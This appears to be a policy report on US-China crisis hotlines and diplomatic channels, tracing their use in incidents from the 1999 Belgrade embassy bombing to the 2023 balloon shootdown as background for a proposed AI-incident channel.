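# Crisis communication channels between the United States and China for technology incidents

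## The channels that link Washington and Beijing

A crisis channel is any agreed way for two governments to reach each other quickly during an incident, by voice, video or text. A hotline is a crisis channel with dedicated equipment and named users at each end. Since the late 1990s the United States and China have set up a secure telephone line between their presidents and another between their defence ministries, and have made several military agreements on notifications and regular meetings. Smaller links cover cybercrime and space. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm.

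After an alarming incident between two armed states, each has to work out what happened and whether the other side meant it, usually with poor information and little time. A crisis channel gives them a chance to establish the facts, explain their intentions and agree on restraint before either acts on a wrong guess.

The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a draft memorandum written two years before Washington and Moscow had a direct line, works through two examples. In the first, American warning systems pick up ambiguous signs of a Soviet attack. Asking the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he was attacking would be useless because his answer would prove nothing. But the president could tell him what the Americans had seen and that US bombers were taking off as a precaution. If an attack was under way, Khrushchev might call it off. If not, he would probably see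 the bombers as defensive. In the second example, a missile or bomber escapes control and heads for the other country. A warning would probably be believable in that case, because a country planning a surprise attack would not start with a single weapon and announce it.

The analysts also saw limits. A leader might be away from the line, or unable to explain quickly what his own forces were doing. General assurances of peace would be "exactly what the other would expect" from an attacker. Governments in a crisis also often want to keep their intentions unclear so that the opponent does not push too far, and the line lets the opponent demand explanations they would rather not give.

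### The Moscow model

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding*, in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It required each government to keep its end of the link running continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum reserved the link for emergencies but did not list qualifying events or set a deadline for a reply. American negotiators had argued against a list. In a working paper of December 1962, quoted in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, they gave one example, a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, and left the rest open.

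The Moscow-Washington hotline carried typed messages over a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. The original proposal was for a telephone, but according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), officials feared that voice could make war more likely through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A hotline interpreter also told Russian Life (2009) that other translators can check a written text and that composing one makes the sender stop and think.

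Washington and Moscow sent twenty messages over their text hotline during the six days of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Simon and Simon conclude from that episode that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating. They also found that it loses value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with its speed. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for the notifications that their arms control agreements required, which left the hotline to the heads of government. The US and Chinese militaries, by contrast, use their one secure line for both conversation and notification.

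### The presidential link

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to a line between their offices during Jiang's state visit in October 1997. The commitment is a single sentence in the White House's *Joint U.S.-China Statement* (1997), which gives its purpose only as "to facilitate direct contact". The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Beijing on 29 April 1998. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists it as a "Direct Secure Telephone Link" that entered into force the same day. The link therefore began as a voice line, unlike the one with Moscow, and both leaders have to be on it at the same time, with interpreters.

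The presidents inaugurated the link in May 1998. A month later, the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) described it as useful for consultation on "important global, regional and bilateral political, security and economic issues". That scope is much wider than an emergency line's and would cover a serious technology incident without any new agreement. The public statements include no procedure for one president's staff to request a call and no deadline for the other's to answer.

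### The Defense Telephone Link

The line between the defence ministries took longer. American officials had pursued it for years before President George W. Bush raised it with his Chinese counterpart, Hu Jintao, in September 2007 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The two ministries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. Chinese officials said it was meant to allow instant contact between defence and military leaders on major issues of common concern, especially in emergencies (Xinhua, *China, US agree on military hotline*, 2008). That April the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call, which was brief. According to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008), he congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister.

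The rules for using the line in a crisis came seven years later, through a different agreement. In 2014 the two ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding ... on Notification of Major Military Activities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014). The original text's first two annexes cover briefings on published policy, such as defence white papers, and invitations to watch exercises. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex requires advance notice of an operation. Participation is voluntary, and either side can leave by written notice.

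The memorandum names the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the American point of contact and the defence ministry's Foreign Affairs Office as the Chinese one. Officers of about colonel's rank are supposed to meet every year to compare lists of the notifications sent. Neither side may show the other's notifications to a third party without written approval, which could make it much harder to warn allies or companies.

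In 2015 the ministries added a third annex, on crisis communication by way of the Defense Telephone Link, and extended the link from voice to video. The USC US-China Institute hosts the annex's full text. A request for a call goes in writing from one authorised agency to the other, with:

- the date of the proposal, and a choice of secure voice, secure video or an ordinary phone line
- the name and title of the official calling and of the official wanted at the other end
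- the reason for the call
- a proposed time, with the time zone, and an alternative

Under the annex, the other side must reply in writing within 24 hours, and the reply may be yes or no. Press accounts usually give the deadline as 48 hours instead. *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, uses that figure. The Jamestown Foundation's more specialised *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024) also describes a required "48-hour response window".

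Under the annex, the caller should normally give 48 hours' notice of a call but may skip this notice during a crisis. Both sides should try to complete a call within 48 hours of the first proposal. If the Pentagon sent an urgent request at 9 a.m. on a Monday, Washington time, the Chinese ministry's answer would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the ministers would ideally complete the call by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

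The 24-hour period in the Defense Telephone Link annex does not get shorter in a crisis. The two sides joined the mechanism voluntarily, and the annex says only that they "should" take each step. Either side can satisfy the rule on replies by promptly refusing in writing. The annex also does not define a crisis, since it takes its scope from the 2008 agreement. In effect, calls have to be scheduled, and a caller who needs an answer within an hour has no agreed right to one.

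Some of the provisions sensibly cover calls that cannot go ahead as planned. If the requested official is unavailable during a crisis, either side may propose a substitute. If the two sides cannot agree on a time, either may delegate the call to a more junior official. If the secure line is out of service, they should consider using an ordinary one.

A channel's usefulness also depends on what the person who answers can decide. When the Jamestown Foundation published its analysis, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces. The foundation concluded that his job was largely military diplomacy. He could have passed an American defence secretary's message to his superiors, but he probably could not have ordered a ship to turn round.

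### Maritime talks and field commanders

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the oldest of the military arrangements, provides for meetings and has no hotline, though it often appears in lists of hotlines. Defense Secretary William Cohen and his counterpart Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement ... on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for annual meetings, normally lasting two or three days, between delegations led by an admiral or general. They discuss such things as search and rescue, the rules of navigation and how ships should communicate when they encounter each other. Expert working groups can discuss particular items. Either side can also propose a special meeting on a specific concern through its defence attachés or other diplomatic channels, but both must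 agree to it, and the agreement sets no deadline. The meetings can help officers sort out an incident afterwards or make another less likely.

A second memorandum from 2014, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, covers the safety of encounters between the two countries' naval vessels and military aircraft. The department published a supplement in 2015 for encounters between aircraft. These rules for captains and pilots may prevent collisions, but they do not provide a communication channel between Washington and Beijing.

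Field commanders provide a middle level of contact. China divides its forces among theatre commands, each responsible for a region, and the nearest American equivalent is Indo-Pacific Command. In September 2024 its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command. Calls at this level are useful because both participants command the ships and aircraft involved. But a Jamestown Foundation analysis from that year found no record of a standing theatre-level hotline between China and any other country, or of a formal procedure for one. Without one, a call like Paparo's depends on both governments being willing to arrange it at the time.

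Two years later, contact also opened at the theatre-command level. The commander of China's Eastern Theatre Command, whose area includes the Taiwan Strait, met the US commander in Canada for their first bilateral talks. The Chinese commentary *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么* ("What the restoration of theatre-level communication between the Chinese and US militaries means", 2026) presents the meeting as a step towards contact where friction is most likely. That is a fair description, though a first meeting is not a standing communication line.

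| Channel | Who is at each end | How contact starts | Time to reply | Recent public activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential link, 1998 | The two presidents | No published procedure | None published | Presidents met in Beijing, May 2026 |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Defence ministers or other senior officials | Written request; 48 hours' notice, or none in a crisis | 24 hours, in writing; call preferably within 48 | Ministers' video call, September 2025 |
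| Maritime agreement, 1998 | Delegations under an admiral or general | Annual meeting; special meetings if both agree | None | Talks in Shanghai, April 2025 |
| Notification memorandum, 2014 | Office of the Secretary of Defense; defence ministry's Foreign Affairs Office | Voluntary notification | None, except for calls under the 2015 annex | Related defence policy talks, December 2025 |
| Theatre commanders | Indo-Pacific Command; a Chinese theatre command | Case by case | None | Eastern Theatre meeting, 2026 |

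### Contacts that need no special line

Governments can also communicate in a crisis without any of this equipment, through calls and meetings between presidents, advisers and ministers. The White House's *Accomplishments of U.S.-China Summit* (1997) lists an agreement between the two presidents that the US national security adviser and the secretaries of state and defense would exchange regular visits with their Chinese counterparts. This gives the United States a route to China's foreign minister that does not depend on either country's armed forces. The route has no set reply time, and its usefulness depends a good deal on whether the two officials know each other.

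Embassies are the slowest channel and the hardest to do without. An ambassador can hand over a document, explain it and report how the other side took it. After a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft collided in 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing placed the calls to the foreign ministry. There is reason to keep diplomats involved even when a faster line works. According to Simon and Simon's study of the 1967 messages, the hotline displaced slower contacts that might have produced valuable information. Diplomats can also talk without formal relations. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) points out that American and Chinese officials held regular talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, even during nuclear threats and although neither government recognised the other.

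### What was working in late 2026

Military contact between the two countries has been intermittent, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that a channel is in use. China cut off military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. They resumed only after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen them, as DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* reported.

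The defence ministers were in touch again by late 2025. Dong held a video call with the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in September at Hegseth's request, according to Reuters (2025). The two met in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reported that Hegseth then announced they would set up military-to-military channels. Officials from both ministries held policy talks in December. The U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, said its representative had linked such channels to the president's wider efforts toward stable relations with China.

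Hegseth's announcement may not have led to a new line. Freeman and McFarland called it a "longstanding ritual" and expected no practical effect. They had grounds for this, since the two governments have negotiated a series of such mechanisms since the 1990s and China has rarely used them in an actual crisis. The journal The Watch similarly judged that the military talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link.

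Later events have partly supported the sceptics. In September 2026 officials were still discussing how to improve military communication ahead of Xi's visit to Washington, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries had created a crisis communications group in 2020, and this was the fourth meeting under the present name. The United States sent Cynthia Carras, a principal director in the Pentagon's policy office, and China sent Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of the bureau that handles military relations with the Americas and Oceania. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to the US summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications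 Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither government's account of the meeting identifies a new line in service.

In late 2026, the two militaries had working contacts among ministers, field commanders and the mid-level officials who look after the procedures. There is less evidence about the hotlines themselves. A video call between ministers shows that they can reach each other when both want to, whatever equipment carries the call. On 13 November, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, was asked about possible visits to China by the US defense secretary and the Indo-Pacific commander. Chen confirmed neither visit but said that the two defence establishments had "maintained coordination on dialogues at different levels", in the words of Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

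## What happened when one side called in a military crisis

In the military crises between the United States and China since 1999, American diplomats usually reached someone on the Chinese side within a day. Presidents and defence ministers had much more difficulty, because Chinese leaders put off their calls for days or refused them. After one refusal in 2023, the two countries' defence ministers held no substantive talks for fourteen months. The reasons varied. In 2001 Chinese officials apparently had not worked out what had happened or what they wanted, while in 2022 they cut contact as a penalty for what had happened.

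### The embassy bombing in Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999 (early morning on 8 May in Beijing), American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty staff. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu, 2008) reconstructs the contacts that followed, partly from interviews with a senior Chinese officer and an American analyst.

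The US ambassador, James Sasser, contacted the Foreign Ministry the same morning and apologised for what he called a terrible mistake. But it was night in Washington, and Chinese officials heard nothing from there until evening. The CIA director and the defense secretary then explained in a joint statement that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. Clinton, speaking briefly to reporters in Oklahoma, called the bombing a tragic mistake and then defended the air campaign. On Saturday evening, Washington time, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright hand-delivered a letter to the Chinese embassy in which she expressed deep regret and accused China of siding with the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic.

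On Sunday 9 May, Clinton sent Jiang a letter of apology and asked to talk over the year-old presidential link. The Chinese side declined to arrange the call. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999), Clinton also wanted Jiang's help in restraining the crowds that were throwing rocks at the US embassy in Beijing, where Sasser was trapped.

The phone in Beijing may never have rung, although people often remember this as a call that nobody answered. The White House press secretary, Joe Lockhart, said at the time that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message saying he was willing to talk when Jiang was ready, and that the next move was Jiang's. Jiang was certainly able to talk by phone, because on Monday he spoke to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over the Moscow-Beijing hotline.

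US officials did reach some of their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing. Ambassador Sasser was in touch with the Foreign Ministry within hours, and the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, received him on 10 May. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites Belgrade as a case in which US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, which is true of the two presidents but too strong for other officials.

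Wu is the main source for Beijing's reasons for declining the call. By his account, Chinese leaders met on the morning of 8 May, believed that the attack was deliberate, and settled on a list of conditions before Clinton had written to anyone. Tang gave Sasser the list two days later. China wanted an open and official apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment for those responsible. In the meantime the leadership had postponed high-level military contacts and suspended talks on human rights. Declining the call fits the same pattern of pressure. Jiang had also argued for closer relations with Washington, and the bombing had made that position embarrassing at home.

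Clinton began to meet the conditions on 10 May, when he apologised publicly. Chinese media broadcast American apologies the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’* reported that on 13 May he signed a condolence book in front of the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, who said Jiang was ready to talk. The presidents spoke on the night of 14 May, Beijing time. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Clinton requested the call. Clinton promised an investigation, and Jiang acknowledged the apology and asked him to publish the findings.

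Wu thinks the call marked a drop in tension, but he puts the turning point four days earlier, at Clinton's public apology. The call confirmed a settlement that letters, ambassadors and television had already made possible. China had also responded to the most urgent concern, the safety of American diplomats, before the call. On the evening of 9 May, Vice President Hu Jintao promised on Chinese television to protect foreign missions. By then crowds had badly damaged the embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu.

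An earlier call might have helped with the crowds, but Clinton would have repeated an explanation of the bombing that Chinese leaders had already heard and did not believe. Wu thinks that a prompt statement from Clinton offering an apology, punishment and compensation might have produced a very different reaction. He also faults Beijing for deciding so early that the attack was deliberate.

President George H. W. Bush tried to phone Deng Xiaoping after the Tiananmen killings in June 1989 and got no answer, although no hotline existed then. In 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin asked a Chinese operator to connect him to Mao Zedong. The operator called him a revisionist and refused. Premier Zhou Enlai told Richard Nixon the story three years later and laughed, according to a 1999 Los Angeles Times column.

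### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane with 24 people aboard collided with a Chinese F-8 fighter about 65 miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 nearly crashed too, but landed at a Chinese military airfield.

Communication between the two militaries was working in the months before the collision. Each complained to the other, but neither changed what it was doing. At a maritime safety meeting in Honolulu in May 2000, officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) told the Americans that their reconnaissance flights were coming too close to the coast. The Americans said the flights would continue. From December, the United States protested against dangerous interceptions. Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part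 I* (2026) that he approved another warning a few weeks before the collision. The defence attaché in Beijing delivered it, but Blair never found out whether it got any further than the first meeting.

The times below are in Beijing time and come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) and participants' recollections.

- 1 April, 09:07: the planes collide. The EP-3 lands at Lingshui, on Hainan, 26 minutes later.
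- Around midday: the US embassy has asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry and has had no reply.
- 15:00: Pacific Command publishes a statement asking China to return the crew and the plane.
- 19:00 or about 21:00: Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong receives the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The American accounts disagree about the hour.
- About 22:00: Beijing announces the collision.
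- 3 April, around midnight: the US defence attaché, Brigadier General Neal Sealock, sees the crew for the first time.
- 4 April: Jiang leaves for Latin America.
- 5 to 8 April: the US embassy submits six drafts of a letter.
- 11 April: Prueher delivers the final letter. The crew flies out the next morning.

The first contact took ten to twelve hours, and the participants give several explanations. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis, says in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that nobody in China's senior leadership seemed to be available that Sunday. He heard later that most of the leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The Foreign Ministry apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. Prueher believed that Chinese officials wanted to agree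 on a plan before they talked to anyone. Chinese participants at a seminar in Beijing some years later also told Blair that they had not figured out what to do. He learned there that Beijing had received five reports from Hainan, all different, from sources including the navy, the army, the party and the provincial governor.

These explanations are compatible. An official with five versions of an event on the desk has a good reason to let the phone ring.

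In the Chinese account, Beijing answered fairly quickly, but the United States had already gone public with demands. Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident between China and the United States*, says that the Chinese leadership decided how to respond and that Zhou met Prueher the same day to protest. Tang objects to Pacific Command's statement at three in the afternoon, which did not mention the missing Chinese pilot, and to the three American warships that then stayed near Hainan. Wu agrees that the statement ruled out a quiet settlement. Pacific Command had issued it partly because officials in Washington were asleep and had no coordinated policy yet.

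The first meeting settled nothing. Zhou accused the Americans of ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and demanded an apology. Prueher, a former naval pilot, rejected every point and later said that the two sides wasted two days arguing over whose fault it was. He also explained, based on how aircraft fly, why the slower plane could not have caused the crash, and this may have had some effect. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese diplomats in the room looked shocked at the explanation. Moriarty guessed that they had just realised the PLA had misled them. This is weak evidence, since he was judging by their expressions, but a meeting can get facts to parts of the other government that have not heard them.

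The embassy's contact with the Foreign Ministry did not give it direct contact with the people who held the crew. The ministry told the embassy that it could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept Sealock waiting until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the Foreign Ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the Defence Ministry. Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to the island, recalled that his Chinese counterparts there had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what officials in the capital were doing.

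Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis at the time, says in The Wire China's account that neither Jiang nor his foreign and defence ministers would take a call, which frustrated the White House. Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to call Vice Premier Qian Qichen and was told he was "not available", since he was travelling with Jiang. Johnson remembers that the process virtually stopped while Jiang was away. His recollection is hard to reconcile with Tang's chronology, in which Jiang put Hu Jintao in charge before leaving and Zhou held eleven rounds of talks with Prueher between 5 and 10 April. Jiang was not due back until 17 April, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the crew was home by then.

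The two governments made progress through written messages that they had not made by phone. Powell sent Qian a letter on 4 April through the Chinese ambassador in Washington, and the Congressional Research Service identifies it as an apparent turning point. The two sides mainly negotiated over a letter that Prueher would sign. China wanted the Americans to apologise, to admit that the plane had entered Chinese territory without permission, and to thank China for looking after the crew. By Tang's account, the first draft expressed only concern about the pilot. The embassy presented the third as final and approved by President George W. Bush, but China sent it back. China also rejected the fourth, which set a deadline of 7 May for returning the plane. The fifth dropped the deadline and used the words "very sorry", and a sixth made small changes.

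In the final text, the United States said it was very sorry for the loss of the pilot and for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. American officials said this was not an apology, but Tang's language experts advised him that between governments it was one. China released the crew after detaining them for eleven days.

Prueher had also prepared unofficial routes. When he arrived as ambassador, an aide to Jiang warned him that the Foreign Ministry would not always pass on his views as he would like, and named two men close to Jiang who could. Prueher had tea with both before there was any crisis, and he went through them during the standoff when he thought his message was getting distorted.

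American officials had to judge Chinese intentions mostly by observation. The White House wanted to know whether Beijing was testing a new president. Wilder's analysts answered that one reckless pilot was probably responsible. They noticed that Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack American missions, and that Jiang had gone ahead with a long foreign trip, which he was unlikely to have done if he expected a fight. Blair gave the defense secretary the same judgement. They seem to have been right, which was fortunate because no one with authority in Beijing was on the line to correct them.

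The Pentagon suggested using the 1998 maritime agreement for the follow-up talks. China declined, ruled out a meeting between the two militaries, and had its Foreign Ministry lead the talks instead.

### General Milley's calls, 2020 and 2021

In the autumn of 2020, the Chinese side feared that the United States might start a conflict. Chinese scholars had been saying since August that the Trump administration might provoke one to win the November election. By mid-October, PLA officers were accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's principal military adviser, gave the dates in a memorandum for Congress (Milley, in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*).

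On 22 October Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley to contact his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley's staff passed the request to the defence attaché's office in Beijing on 26 October. The two generals spoke by video over the Defense Telephone Link on 30 October, four days after the request and eight days after Esper's order. Milley wrote that he had no other means of communicating with the PLA and that a request took "days if not weeks", so this call was arranged relatively quickly.

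Milley told Li that the United States was not going to attack and that everyone should stay calm, according to his Senate testimony, carried by PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*. Chinese officers had already heard much the same. The two militaries' crisis communications group had met on 28 and 29 October, and on the second day a PLA spokesperson said publicly that Esper had assured China he had no plans for a military crisis. Milley's call repeated the reassurance at a higher level and came from an officer Li had already talked to twice, which may have made it more convincing.

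A second call was harder to get. On 3 November Milley's staff asked for one on 18 November, but Milley's timeline includes no call on that date and no Chinese explanation. Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November. In mid-December the PLA refused to attend a maritime safety meeting. On 31 December the PLA requested a call and offered 8 or 15 January. The generals spoke on 8 January, 66 days after the American request and eight days after the Chinese one. The call came two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, but the riot did not prompt the Chinese request, which was made about a week before it.

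The effect of the calls is hard to judge. Milley's timeline ends on 30 January with reports that the PLA was lowering its readiness. By then the election was over and a new president had been in office for ten days, so Chinese commanders had other reasons to relax.

The calls also got Milley into trouble at home. The public learned of them in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. According to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), the book described the calls as secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China if he received an order to attack. Milley testified that he had coordinated both calls with the staffs of Esper and the acting secretary who replaced him, according to Good Morning America (2021). Task & Purpose (2021) reported that he also told a House committee he would not tip off an enemy about an actual plan. An officer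 who reassures a rival in a crisis will probably have to defend the call later, and good records of who approved it will help.

### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and had warned against the visit for weeks. Xi had raised Taiwan with Biden in a phone call on 28 July. China began large military exercises around the island on 4 August, and the White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, that day to protest.

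On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry, citing Pelosi's visit, announced the cancellation of talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants. A few days later a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, blamed the tension on the United States and said that communication required sincerity. American officials called the cancellations irresponsible and said they raised the risk of an accident.

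This case differs from the earlier ones because neither government was confused about what had happened. Their presidents had discussed Taiwan five days before Pelosi landed. China cancelled talks in retaliation for her visit. It cut routine exchanges between military officers but did not cancel the Defense Telephone Link or political contact through embassies and foreign ministers. The two militaries would normally use those officer exchanges to discuss how to keep ships and aircraft apart, and many of both were operating in the Taiwan Strait at the time.

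The defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, met in Cambodia on 22 November, 109 days after the announcement and eight days after Biden and Xi had met in Bali. The cancelled talks did not restart.

### The balloon of February 2023

A Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace in late January 2023 and drifted over Montana, where people on the ground saw it. American and Chinese diplomats were in contact before the United States shot it down. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and his deputy raised it with the senior Chinese diplomat in Washington on 1 February. On 3 February the Chinese Foreign Ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course. That day Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing and phoned Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, to tell him.

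An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, but Beijing declined. The Dominican Republic Post includes the refusal in its list of earlier hotline disappointments. The Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, made the refusal public three days later and said that open lines between the militaries were especially important at such a time.

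On 9 February, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said the ministry had refused the call because, by shooting down the balloon, the United States had acted irresponsibly and failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. The shootdown had prompted both the American request and the Chinese refusal, so better telephone equipment would not have resolved the disagreement. The rules for the Defense Telephone Link also allowed China to refuse.

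According to Wilder, Biden could not reach Xi either, despite asking for contact many times during the episode. Wilder says Chinese contacts have told him that their system does not allow leaders "that kind of free play". Wilder was no longer in government in 2023, so his evidence about Biden's requests is second-hand, but it matches what he saw in 2001.

When Austin sought the call, the balloon was already in the sea and Wang had already heard the American position. The call could usefully have established that neither military planned to do anything further, but no one has identified a later incident that resulted from missing it. The greater harm was probably to the relationship, because the defence ministers then lost touch altogether. Blinken and Wang met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, while Austin waited more than a year for a proper conversation with a Chinese defence minister.

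### How contact resumed

Several things besides the balloon kept the defence ministers from talking. Wei left office in March 2023. The United States had sanctioned his successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it turned down a meeting in Singapore that June. Austin and Li shook hands at a dinner there but did not hold talks. Li disappeared from public view in late summer and lost his post in October. China had no defence minister until it appointed Dong Jun at the end of December.

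Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact when they met in California on 15 November 2023. Contacts resumed over the next ten months, roughly from the top down. General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, spoke to his Chinese counterpart by video on 21 December. The defence policy talks resumed in Washington in January 2024, seventeen months after China had cancelled them. Officers met again under the maritime agreement in April. Austin and Dong held a video call on 16 April and met in Singapore at the end of May. Admiral Paparo and General Wu Yanan held a call in September, the last step in the restoration.

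Officials resumed the meetings and lines that had existed in 2022 because the two presidents told them to, not because of an agreement on procedure. The restoration was conditional. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering in Laos, and the Chinese defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

### How long contact took

Each wait in the table ends with the contact the caller wanted or, if nobody had asked for a call, with the first meeting of ministers.

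| Case | Contact sought | What worked sooner | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Presidents' call, from 9 May | Ambassador to Foreign Ministry, same morning | 5 days |
| Hainan, 2001 | Meeting at the Foreign Ministry | Crew's own message that they had landed safely | 10 to 12 hours |
| Hainan, 2001 | Access to the crew | Talks at the Foreign Ministry | About 63 hours from the collision |
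| Hainan, 2001 | Call with Jiang or a minister | Letters between Powell and Qian | No call before the crew's release |
| Milley and Li, October 2020 | Video call, from 26 October | Crisis communications group, 28 October | 4 days |
| Milley and Li, January 2021 | Video call, from 3 November | Lower-level video call, 6 January | 66 days; 8 from the Chinese request |
| Taiwan, August 2022 | None; China cancelled talks on 5 August | Ambassador in Washington, 4 August | 109 days to a ministers' meeting |
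| Balloon, February 2023 | Ministers' call, from 4 February | Blinken and Wang by phone, 3 February | About 14 months |

The waits did not get shorter as the two governments added equipment and rules. The longest gaps in contact between ministers came after the Defense Telephone Link had written procedures. Those gaps occurred because relations had become much worse, but the line could not prevent them. Diplomats made contact much sooner in every crisis. There is therefore a poor precedent for a new channel that depends on ministers, or on officers whom Beijing can withdraw in protest.

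I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because there are only five episodes and the waits measure different things. The fourteen-month wait after the balloon incident included a sanctions dispute and the removal of a defence minister, and a call on the first day would have served a different purpose from the call that finally took place.

The cases are also a biased sample. People study crises that went badly in public, and a call that quickly calms one may leave no trace. Milley's calls became public because two journalists wrote a book. Wu describes a better-known success from March 1996, before the presidential link existed, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States was sending two aircraft carrier groups. Chinese officials privately told the Americans that the exercises would stay within limits, and the Americans let the Chinese know that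 the carriers would not enter the Taiwan Strait. If there are many quieter episodes like this one, the table makes contact between the two governments look worse than it is.

Nobody can tell exactly how much prompt calls matter, because a crisis cannot be rerun with the call added or taken away. None of these episodes led to fighting, even when a leader refused to talk, which could mean that prompt calls matter little. But luck played a part, because the EP-3's crew survived. The pilot, Shane Osborn, told The Wire China that if they had died, Americans might have believed that China had shot them down. Delays also mattered less because the physical danger had mostly passed before the waiting began. The bombs had fallen, the plane was on the ground and the balloon was in the sea. If an AI system were still spreading through computer networks in both countries, ten hours without an answer from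 the Foreign Ministry could do far more damage than it did in 2001.

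## How cyber, space and export-control shocks were handled

Many sudden technology disputes between the United States and China bypass their defence ministries. Police and diplomats deal with hacking campaigns, space agencies and companies with satellite near misses, and trade officials with export bans. The two governments launched a hotline for cyber cases in 2016 but seem to have let it lapse within about two years. China rarely answered American satellite collision warnings until October 2025, when its space agency sent a warning of its own. Trade disputes went to the presidents, who settled one serious case in three weeks and another in about three months.

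### The 2015 cyber agreement

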